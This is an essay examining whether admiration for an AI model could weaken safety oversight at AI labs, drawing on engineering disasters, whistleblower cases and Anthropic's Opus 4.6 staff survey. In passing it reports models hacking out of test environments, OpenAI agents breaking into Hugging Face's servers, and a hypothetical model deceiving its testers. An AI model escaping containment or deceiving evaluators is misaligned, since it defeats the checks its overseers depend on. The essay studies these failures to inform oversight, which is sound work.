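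The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the evening's conference call from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, of the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, said he was "appalled", but added that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, disputed Thiokol's reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people aboard died.

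The engineers had reported the danger, and several people could have acted on it. Thiokol's managers only had to repeat their first answer. Two more senior NASA officials, Arnold Aldrich and Jesse Moore, could have called off the launch, but Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at Hardy's centre, decided not to tell them about the engineers' concerns. Aldrich and Moore also didn't know that NASA had formally restricted launches because of the seals, or that Mulloy had waived the restriction six times in a row. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, had also argued for a delay. According to the Online Ethics Center, he alerted the Commission to the call.

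When the evidence is thin, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Thiokol normally had to prove to NASA that its rockets were ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that this time his side had ended up trying to prove that they weren't, and that he hadn't realised it until days later. Boisjoly couldn't quantify the danger, and somebody on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked on a launch at 75°F.

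The evidence was stronger than anyone on the call realised. The Presidential Commission later counted all the flights, including those without damage. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights launched at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If the seven damaged flights had been spread at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300. So oversight failed partly at its first step, because nobody had included the undamaged flights in the comparison.

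The Commission mainly blamed poor communication and management, a view that has dominated discussion of the accident ever since, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the NASA centre where Hardy worked. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed the rules. Since the second shuttle flight, engineers had been finding damage that the design didn't allow for. Each time, they analysed it, decided there was still a margin of safety and agreed to fly. Each safe return made further damage seem more normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance. Some of the engineers who objected in January 1986 had themselves accepted earlier damage.

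Belief in spaceflight explains little of the decision to launch Challenger. NASA was trying to keep to an ambitious schedule, and the Commission concluded that Thiokol had dropped its objection to the launch to please a major customer. It takes only a run of good luck for a risk to seem normal, so this could happen even to people with no feelings about the shuttle. Boisjoly, who argued against the launch, was hardly detached. He later wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that his "whole being was driven to action" by his memory of the damaged seals. At most, faith in the shuttle made it easier to mistake a series of safe returns for proof of a sound design.

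An AI lab could normalise faults in the same way, even if its staff didn't revere the model. If one version deceives its testers and the release goes well, the same behaviour in the next version will look like a known quirk.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA made much the same mistake. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during launch. Foam had broken off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another crew of seven.

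The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that engineers had again been required to prove that the situation was unsafe. NASA had set up new safety offices after Challenger, but they got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. The Board also put more weight on belief than the Challenger inquiry had. Borrowing an idea from the policy scholar Garry Brewer, it argued that success on the Moon had left NASA seeing itself as a "perfect place", with little curiosity about what outsiders might know. It also paid close attention to budget cuts and a fixed date for finishing part of the space station.

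### Titan

Stockton Rush, the chief executive of OceanGate, had nearly all the authority at the company. OceanGate took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in Titan, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. Many engineers distrusted carbon fibre under repeated deep-sea pressure. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected Titan, listed its defects in a report and asked for proper tests of the hull. Rush dismissed him within days. Lochridge complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OceanGate sued him, and he eventually dropped the complaint. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing Rush and four others.

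The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation reported in August 2025 that the deaths had been preventable. It found that OceanGate had discouraged people from raising safety concerns by firing staff and threatening to fire them. In July 2022 people aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced, and the hull sensors gave different readings afterwards. OceanGate continued diving without finding the cause. The Board also criticised the workplace safety agency for handling Lochridge's complaint slowly. That complaint might have brought in someone with the power to stop the dives.

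Rush evidently believed in Titan, because he piloted it himself. He had told one critic that he was tired of people in the industry using safety arguments to stop innovation. OceanGate was short of money by 2023 and had asked staff to defer their pay, but that doesn't explain why Rush, its chief executive, would get into an unsafe submersible.

His employees were different. Lochridge saw the danger and said so, and what happened to him gave the others good reason to be afraid. OceanGate therefore shows what can happen when a leader reveres a product and staff fear the leader. It is much weaker evidence about a lab whose staff also admire the model.

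### Theranos

Theranos, a Silicon Valley company, claimed it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, asked for something close to reverence. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, recounts that Holmes told staff she was building a religion and that those who didn't believe should leave. She also called the company's latest device the most important thing humanity had ever built.

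Two of the people who reported Theranos to regulators were recent graduates. Tyler Shultz joined because Holmes's vision excited him. Theranos said its syphilis test would catch 95% of cases, but he saw it catch 65% in one trial and 80% in another. In 2014 he wrote to a New York regulator under a false name and emailed his concerns to Holmes. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, sent an insulting reply, and Shultz left. Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, left around the same time. In 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that oversees medical laboratories, and its inspectors found that the company was putting patients at risk.

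Some senior staff at Theranos objected or resigned, though people often tell the story as one of brave juniors and silent seniors. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director, asked for a delay before the company began testing the public in 2013. He later testified at Holmes's trial that he had felt pressure to vouch for tests he didn't trust. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a senior scientist, resigned just before the launch. But senior staff mostly didn't go to a regulator. They had careers and professional licences to lose, and Theranos made staff sign confidentiality agreements and sent lawyers after people it suspected of talking. It also kept its teams apart, so few people saw all the evidence.

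The people who worked with Theranos's device every day were among the first to see its faults, which suggests that reverence for it hadn't blinded them. Faith in the device lasted longest among people who seldom saw it at work, including George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the board and believed Elizabeth Holmes over his own grandson. At an AI lab, that would make directors and senior managers a greater worry than testers. But Theranos's leaders also deceived people, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors. Executives who know that a product doesn't work have some reason other than reverence for failing to stop it.

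### Submarines

The US Navy's submarine service is as devoted as any of these organisations, and it too once let a vessel, the submarine Thresher, go to sea despite a warning. Thresher sank during a test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 men aboard, probably after a pipe joint failed. Shipyard workers had recently checked 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the checks didn't delay the ship. They found that about 14% were below standard, which meant more than 400 bad joints in total if the rest were no better.

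The Navy responded with a safety programme called SUBSAFE. For every part that keeps the sea out or helps the submarine get back to the surface, someone must produce "objective quality evidence", a record of a test or measurement that others can check. Without it, the Navy won't certify the submarine. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson explains how SUBSAFE divides authority. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't relax a technical requirement. A separate technical authority decides which options are acceptable, the manager chooses among those, and a third group checks that everyone has complied. Staff also hear the story of Thresher in training every year.

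Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, but it has never lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. (Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men, was not certified.) Many of the early losses involved much cruder boats, so the comparison exaggerates SUBSAFE's effect, but the Navy had also lost three submarines in the 18 years before SUBSAFE began. Submariners were presumably as committed in 1962 as in 1964, so the change in rules explains the improvement better than devotion does.

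The programme strictly demanded evidence, but from 1985 to 2017 it failed to catch Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a Tacoma foundry who was falsifying test results for steel used in submarine hulls. She suggested to investigators that she had sometimes changed a failing result because she thought it was stupid to test the steel at −100°F.

Naval nuclear propulsion shows that there is more than one way to organise safety. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme from the late 1940s until 1982, and his office was responsible for both building the reactors and keeping them safe, whereas SUBSAFE deliberately separates those interests. Rickover was domineering and often rude, and he inspired the kind of devotion Weber described. Yet the Navy reports no reactor accident in more than 70 years of operation.

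Rickover sought out bad news. His representatives in the shipyards wrote to him directly, so their local managers couldn't filter what he heard. In a 1982 speech he said managers should teach staff to argue forcefully for views opposed to their own. He answered to the Navy and to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose safety advisers reviewed his designs. He also went to sea on the first trials of nearly every nuclear submarine, but Rush went down in Titan too, so a leader's willingness to risk his own life doesn't show that a vessel is safe. Rickover's engineers could report a problem and expect him to want the details, whereas Lochridge lost his job for reporting one.

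### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s a group at Berkeley, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, began to study organisations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents. They watched flight operations on aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that even a very junior sailor on a carrier's deck could stop a landing. In quiet periods people followed rank, but when things got busy they deferred to whoever knew most about the problem.

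In one story from this research, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson lost a tool on the deck, where it could have wrecked a jet engine, and reported it. The ship sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land while the crew searched, and the next day his commander praised him at a ceremony. He was praised even though he had caused the problem and stopping had been expensive, so everyone watching learned that they could safely report their own mistakes. A few companies have tried something similar. Biyalogorsky and colleagues mention a former head of Kodak who called one abandoned project "the world's fastest failure" and counted a team as successful when it rightly gave up on a product.

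In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested this optimistic research against the history of American nuclear weapons. There had been no accidental detonation, but he found a long list of near misses. He also found that military discipline and loyalty, which should have made people careful, could lead them to hide mistakes and protect the institution's reputation. A bomber crew may be as committed as a carrier crew, but a near miss with a nuclear weapon is harder to admit than a lost tool. Staff at AI labs might likewise be happy to report a model's small faults but much less happy to report one that could end the product.

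### Choosing cases because they failed

Public inquiries only examine projects that went badly, which distorts the evidence. Suppose that passionate believers run 80 of every 100 ambitious projects, and that one in ten projects fails whether or not its leaders believe in it. Someone who studies ten failures will find that believers ran about eight of them, and may well conclude that belief is dangerous, although in this example it does not affect the failure rate.

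Essilor's Varilux lens, a famous success, began without any market research and sold slowly at first, as did the company's new lens, which became an expensive failure. The same confidence, in many of the same people, led to both. Managers who remembered Varilux weren't irrational to expect sales of the new lens to pick up, at least for the first year or two.

Believers do sometimes stop, but those cases are easier to overlook because a collection of disasters leaves them out. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria that can live in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another scientist telephoned to object. Three years later, he and other leaders of the field publicly asked their colleagues to pause some of its most exciting work until they understood the risks. No accident followed, so no commission examined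 the part their enthusiasm had played. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, until November because it feared misuse.

The high-reliability research has the opposite fault, since the Berkeley group chose organisations for their good records. Other organisations may encourage people to report bad news and defer to expertise, and still have accidents. An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes all day, so it gets constant practice and quick feedback, whereas an AI lab releases a major model a few times a year, and some of the worst dangers may never have appeared before.

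Comparisons within one organisation are more trustworthy because they hold more things constant. After losing the submarine Thresher, the Navy had much the same people and the same pride, but different rules about who could waive a requirement. At Essilor and Lafarge, the believers in charge were replaced by less attached managers, who recommended stopping. The Navy's experience suggests that devoted people can run a dangerous project safely if someone who isn't responsible for cost or schedule can say no. The Essilor and Lafarge cases suggest that belief is harmful where the test for stopping is vague or easy to ignore.

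For an AI lab, the equivalent comparison would cover every release decision over several years, including delays and false alarms. A researcher would record who asked for a delay, what evidence the lab demanded from them, and how attached the decision-maker was to the model. If admirers and sceptics delayed releases equally often when given the same evidence, the schedule or money would be a better explanation than reverence. If admirers demanded more proof of danger, even for models that earned the company little, reverence would be part of the explanation.

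## What happened to AI lab staff who objected?

No AI lab has published a record of its release decisions that would allow such a comparison. But there are public cases in which someone inside a company objected, and they at least show what held each objection back. Usually it was a contract, a financial stake or a manager. Devotion to a model clearly played a part in only one case, where it led an engineer to speak out.

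### Two objectors at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with several colleagues on the dangers of large language models. They discussed the energy these models use, the prejudices they absorb from the internet, and people's habit of finding meaning in any fluent text. By then Google was using one such model, BERT, in almost every English-language search.

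Gebru submitted the paper for internal review, as researchers normally do. Her manager approved it, but executives then blocked it, according to *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a case collection from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit in Berlin. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree on a date to leave. She also criticised Google's record on diversity in an email to an internal group. In December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

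Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. His objection could have come from admiration for language models, a wish to protect Google's search business, or a belief that the paper was one-sided. Managerial control looks like the best explanation, because Google was supervising its research more tightly in general. Reuters reported that month that Google had started a special review of papers on sensitive topics and, in at least three cases, had asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. About 7,000 people signed a letter supporting Gebru, and members of Congress wrote to Google. The paper came out in March 2021.

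Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the same company, got into trouble for thinking too highly of a model. In late 2021 he began testing LaMDA, a chatbot Google had not yet released, for hateful and discriminatory language. He talked to it about religion and rights and came to believe it was a person. In April 2022 he sent executives a document called "Is LaMDA Sentient?", and two senior people looked into the claim and rejected it. Lemoine then invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee. Google put him on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. The Washington Post published his story days later, and Google dismissed him in July.

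Lemoine felt both affection for LaMDA and something like moral deference. In a last message to about 200 colleagues, he called it a sweet kid and asked them to take care of it. He still seems to have seen its ordinary faults, since he later told Business Insider that it had produced racial and religious stereotypes in his tests. But he wanted Google's engineers to get LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, which would have let the model veto its own tests.

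Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had made claims like Lemoine's. Some of them were impressed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the two executives who rejected Lemoine's claim, wrote in *The Economist* that June that he had felt the ground shift under his feet when talking to LaMDA. He still did not accept that it was a person.

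### OpenAI's board and its staff

The most powerful people to object at any AI lab were OpenAI's directors, whose legal duty was to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. On November 17, 2023, four of the six dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the four, said the next year that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

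Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, then signed the staff's letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. When Altman returned, Toner, Sutskever and a third director, Tasha McCauley, left the board. WilmerHale, a law firm OpenAI hired to review the dismissal, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. So although the staff overruled a board that could have stopped a dangerous model, the board was not trying to stop one when it dismissed Altman.

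Loyalty to Altman, the coming share sale, which valued the company at about $86 billion, and pressure from colleagues all gave staff reasons to sign. One employee told Business Insider that long-serving staff had phoned others late on a Sunday night to urge them to sign. The directors also made it easy to side against them by refusing to explain themselves. Attachment to GPT explains very little, since the staff were threatening to leave the company that owned it. However, Microsoft had rights to the technology, so staff may have expected to keep working with it.

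Two people who had taken concerns to OpenAI's board also lost their positions. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester, was so awed by an early version of GPT-4 in 2022 that he put aside other work to test it. He concluded that the testing project was too small and that the safety measures didn't work, and he told a board member. He recalls in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, that OpenAI then removed him from the project.

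Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, told board members in a memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies. In April 2024, OpenAI fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, The Decoder reported. According to Aschenbrenner, whose account thezvi covers in *OpenAI #8*, a company lawyer asked him whether he and his team were loyal to the company and what he had done during the board crisis. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, OpenAI was testing his loyalty to the company rather than his opinion of GPT.

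### The cost of criticising OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. According to AIWI, he risked losing about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth.

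After Vox published the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI dropped them. Kokotajlo kept his shares. According to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. The terms gave former employees the same reason to stay silent whether they adored GPT or thought it dangerous, so their silence is not evidence of reverence.

Kokotajlo believed that OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI but wasn't ready to handle it. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks, which he blamed on the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams. He objected because he thought the technology would soon be very capable.

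In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn*. They asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, to set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed. Seven signed by name, and of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier lab. He said he had no particular complaint about his employer. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. Their anonymity suggests they feared the company, since people too attached to GPT to criticise it would hardly have signed.

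Jan Leike had left OpenAI a few weeks earlier, after arguing with its leaders for some time about the company's priorities. His team had also struggled to get enough computing power for its research. When he resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). By August, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left.

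Leike's specific complaints were about priorities and resources. The phrase "shiny products" could describe managers dazzled by their own models, but a company racing to sell products would leave a safety team short of computing power whether or not its managers admired those products.

### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's xAI, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, above all with its chatbot Grok. He claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored this. He also claims that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to give company leaders a presentation on safety.

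If Kim is right, one manager kept him from reaching people who might have listened, which can be explained without any admiration for Grok. These are one side's claims, and there seems to have been no ruling yet. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit.

Two disputes at OpenAI in February 2026 were mainly about business. A researcher resigned over the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, fearing it would lead to users being manipulated. The company fired a senior safety executive who had opposed letting ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO reports that OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, and that she called the allegation "absolutely false".

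Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same week with a two-page letter warning that "the world is in peril". Sharma wrote that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but he did not describe any fault in Claude that colleagues had refused to see.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is more informative because he had money to lose and named a cause. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he expected the race to push it into cutting corners, and he thought colleagues were sometimes too afraid of OpenAI and China. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, wrote that its staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, whereas Anthropic's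 understood the risks and raced anyway because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. That faith in the company could weaken oversight even if nobody revered Claude, because any delay would seem to hand the lead to someone worse.

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed the researcher who resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, names them as Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligent AI under control. Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried, and mentioned that models from several developers had hacked their way out of test environments.

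Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had done this, so he was publicly criticising his own company's product, though Anthropic had already disclosed the incidents. Earlier that summer, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had signed a letter calling for ways to slow down automated AI development. Reverence does not seem to have kept staff from speaking, although most of what they said concerned AI in general rather than Claude.

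David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October and wrote an essay for The Atlantic. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports Robinson's view that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and now "sprints from one launch to the next". He called his former colleagues smart and well-meaning, and wanted AI companies to adopt the slow planning and layered backups used at nuclear power stations. OpenAI responded that it was tightening the security of its tests and working more with outside testers. Robinson blamed haste, which competition explains better than reverence for a model does.

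A few days later OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact, and he says he was told he was fired for how he communicated with it. OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

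Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak says he followed the rules as they stood while OpenAI was still writing them. Balesni had been talking to other companies about keeping models' reasoning open to inspection, and says senior people knew and approved. Wang, who had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting, says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They don't claim that OpenAI fired them for a particular warning about a model, although Balesni wrote elsewhere that they had put safety before the company's short-term interests. Outsiders can't settle who is right, because OpenAI has given few details.

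Whoever is right, the letter is good evidence that committed people can be critics. The three write that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives" and that they are immensely proud of their work there. They end with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff posted in support of Altman in November 2023. They also worried about their colleagues. Even a justified dismissal can frighten people if nobody explains it, and the three argued that if conduct that was normal in September could get someone fired in October, everyone still at OpenAI would have to guess what was allowed.

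### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's collection

AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases for its 2026 collection and published 22 of them, six with named whistleblowers and 16 with anonymous ones. All six named people raised their concerns internally before going outside the company, and in every case the company changed something. Three later founded organisations, and one still works for the company they complained about. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two court cases and about £10,000 but can't find work.

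Only two of the six cases, Gebru's and Kokotajlo's, mainly concern how companies that build large language models treat critics of the technology. Frances Haugen's disclosures concerned Facebook's effects on its users. Jack Poulson resigned over a censored search engine that Google was planning for China, and Shane Jones complained about violent and sexual pictures from a Microsoft image generator. The finding that every company changed something is also less encouraging than it sounds, because complaints that change nothing are less likely to become well known.

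The anonymous cases all come from the twelve months to February 2026 and reached the public through journalists. Six involve OpenAI and five involve xAI. Insiders said in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. More than 30 current and former xAI workers reported that Grok had produced sexual images of children at users' request. AIWI says xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. A shortage of time and staff is enough to explain why oversight failed in these cases.

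One of the OpenAI cases shows why insiders might fear even anonymous disclosure. The company's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages, and used it to work out which employees could have seen leaked information.

AIWI didn't ask the companies for their side. It exists to support whistleblowers, so it has some reason to stress how hard their position is. But its sources are public, mostly news reports and official documents, so others can check them.

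Critics see the most reverence at Anthropic, but OpenAI has the most anonymous cases. In one of AIWI's Anthropic examples, engineers were worried about a Pentagon request that the company drop limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic may have fewer cases because its staff have less to complain about, get better answers inside the company, notice fewer problems, or excuse more of them. The counts are consistent with any of these explanations, and they also depend on how many people each lab employs and how closely journalists follow it.

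### How much silence the cases hide

Public cases can't show how often staff stay silent, because nobody knows how many saw a problem. Suppose twenty people at each of two labs notice a serious flaw. At the first lab, ten report it, managers satisfy nine of them, and the tenth goes to a newspaper. At the second, one person reports it, gets no reply, and goes to a newspaper. Each lab has one public case, but half of those who noticed the flaw stayed silent at the first lab and 95% at the second. A third lab, where everyone admired the model too much to notice the flaw, would have no public cases and so would look better than either.

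In the survey of US civil servants, fewer than one in ten of those who had seen wrongdoing reported it outside their agency. AI labs may be quite different, but if the proportion is similar, even a long list of public cases would be a small and unusual sample of what staff have seen.

The figure that campaigners often quote has the same problem. *Call on AI Companies*, a post in which AIWI asks labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, says that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to fix things internally. Because the figure covers only people who went on to a regulator and won money, it leaves out everyone who gave up after speaking to a manager and everyone whose manager resolved the issue.

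### What insiders know about reporting channels

Surveys can reach people who never went public, but the available ones offer limited evidence. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder, gave The Cognitive Revolution early results from an anonymous survey of lab insiders. About 55% were unaware of the whistleblowing policy their company says it has, or didn't know where to find it. More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. Roughly half had little confidence that they could judge whether something was a serious risk, and none was confident that the government would understand a report or act on it.

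It isn't clear how many people answered the survey. If 20 did, 55% is eleven people, and the true share could easily be anywhere between a third and three-quarters. AIWI also recruited respondents through its own contacts and a public appeal. People who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity probably distrust their employers more than their colleagues do, but they may also know more about whistleblowing, so the typical employee could be even less informed.

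Koch's team also talked to about 170 governance researchers and some insiders. One insider said they felt uncomfortable asking about their company's procedures, and another expected that using the official channel would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The Information reported that when AIWI asked companies to publish their policies, one company, which it didn't name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

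These answers point mostly to ignorance and fear. The doubt about judging risks is more ambiguous. It resembles the doubts that accompanied silence among civil servants, and awe of a model could increase it. But anyone might feel this doubt when deciding whether one odd answer among thousands is a warning sign, because nobody has agreed on what a warning sign looks like.

AIWI has since designed a longer survey with Coventry University, open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was still recruiting in June 2026 and doesn't seem to have any published results. The questions cover what concerns people have, how they weigh them, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI promises not to compare or rank companies, which should make people more willing to answer, but the published results won't show whether Anthropic's staff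 speak up less than OpenAI's. A question about how much respondents trust their company's model would help more, because researchers could then compare admirers with sceptics across all six companies without ranking the companies.

### Would reverence leave a record?

Most of the people in these cases ran into confidentiality rules, threats to their shares, managers with other priorities or a race against competitors. People in other industries face similar obstacles. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that whistleblower programmes work better if they offer money, protection and anonymity. Their study covers people who spoke up, so, like the AI lab cases, it provides little evidence about those who stayed silent.

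How much this counts against the reverence account depends on which stage of oversight reverence harms. If managers dismissed reports because they admired the model, the people who made those reports would often know it and could say so publicly after leaving. Leike, Kokotajlo, Robinson and Coxon all had large audiences. They talked about priorities, publicity, haste and rivalry, but none of them seems to have described a manager who excused a fault out of regard for GPT or Claude. That is real evidence against reverence as a common reason for ignoring reports, especially at OpenAI, where most of these people worked.

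These cases are much weaker evidence about whether reverence stops people from noticing faults. A tester who mistakes a strange answer for a deep one sees nothing to report and has no manager to blame. Contracts, dismissals and lawsuits leave documents, so they would dominate the record even if reverence did just as much damage. People who admired a model for years, then changed their minds and could say what they had missed, would be better witnesses. Nobody in these cases has described such a change, but most of them worked on safety or ethics, and people whose job is to look for faults may be the least likely to have experienced one.

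## Has attachment to a model affected safety judgements or releases?

People who object in public are unusual, so a survey Anthropic ran in early 2026 is better evidence of how ordinary staff judge a flagship model. The company relied on the survey for a safety decision.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 that February, Anthropic had to decide whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic worries that such a model could speed up AI research so much that the company's safety checks would fall behind. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the company therefore based its decision mainly on the answers of 16 technical staff. It reported that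 none of them believed better tools could make Opus 4.6 a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months.

### How five alarms became none

At first, eleven people thought such a replacement unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up only with the five who thought it likely or already possible. Several of them had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view, such as doubting that Opus 4.6 could manage a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic says that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities when they thought again.

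METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report that relied on the survey. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted one of the five as a no, although that person never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering something else. METR thought it would be more accurate to say that one person gave no direct answer and the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

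METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a second version written on the assumption that Anthropic would correct this, contains the more serious criticism that the most reassuring answer on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option such as "under 1%", or letting people write in a percentage. thezvi had made a similar objection in *Claude Opus 4.6* when the model came out, arguing that even a 10% chance should have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed.

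METR also thought the wording could lead people to understate the model's abilities. The survey's title included ASL-4, the stricter safety level at issue, and in the first line Anthropic told staff that it would use their answers to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see" within three months. Employees might also feel more pressure in a conversation than on a form. But METR considered the wording and the follow-up minor faults. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of those conversations. thezvi was more suspicious and wondered whether the follow-up had worked as a reminder not to say yes. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review, but METR published it without cuts.

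Following up only with employees who raise an alarm can bias the count, even if nobody pressures them to change their answers. Suppose that 4 of 16 employees think a threshold is near and 12 don't, but a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Then 6 people answer yes, 3 of them by mistake, and 1 person answers no by mistake. A manager who talks only to the 6 will correct the mistaken yeses but not the mistaken no, so the final count will be 3 instead of 4.

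| Whom the manager asks again | Final number of alarms |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 |
| Only the 6 who raised an alarm | 3 |
| Only the 10 who did not | 7 |
| All 16 | 4 |

Anthropic said that nearly a third of its respondents had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, which was a good reason to talk to the other eleven as well.

### What awe would have done to the survey

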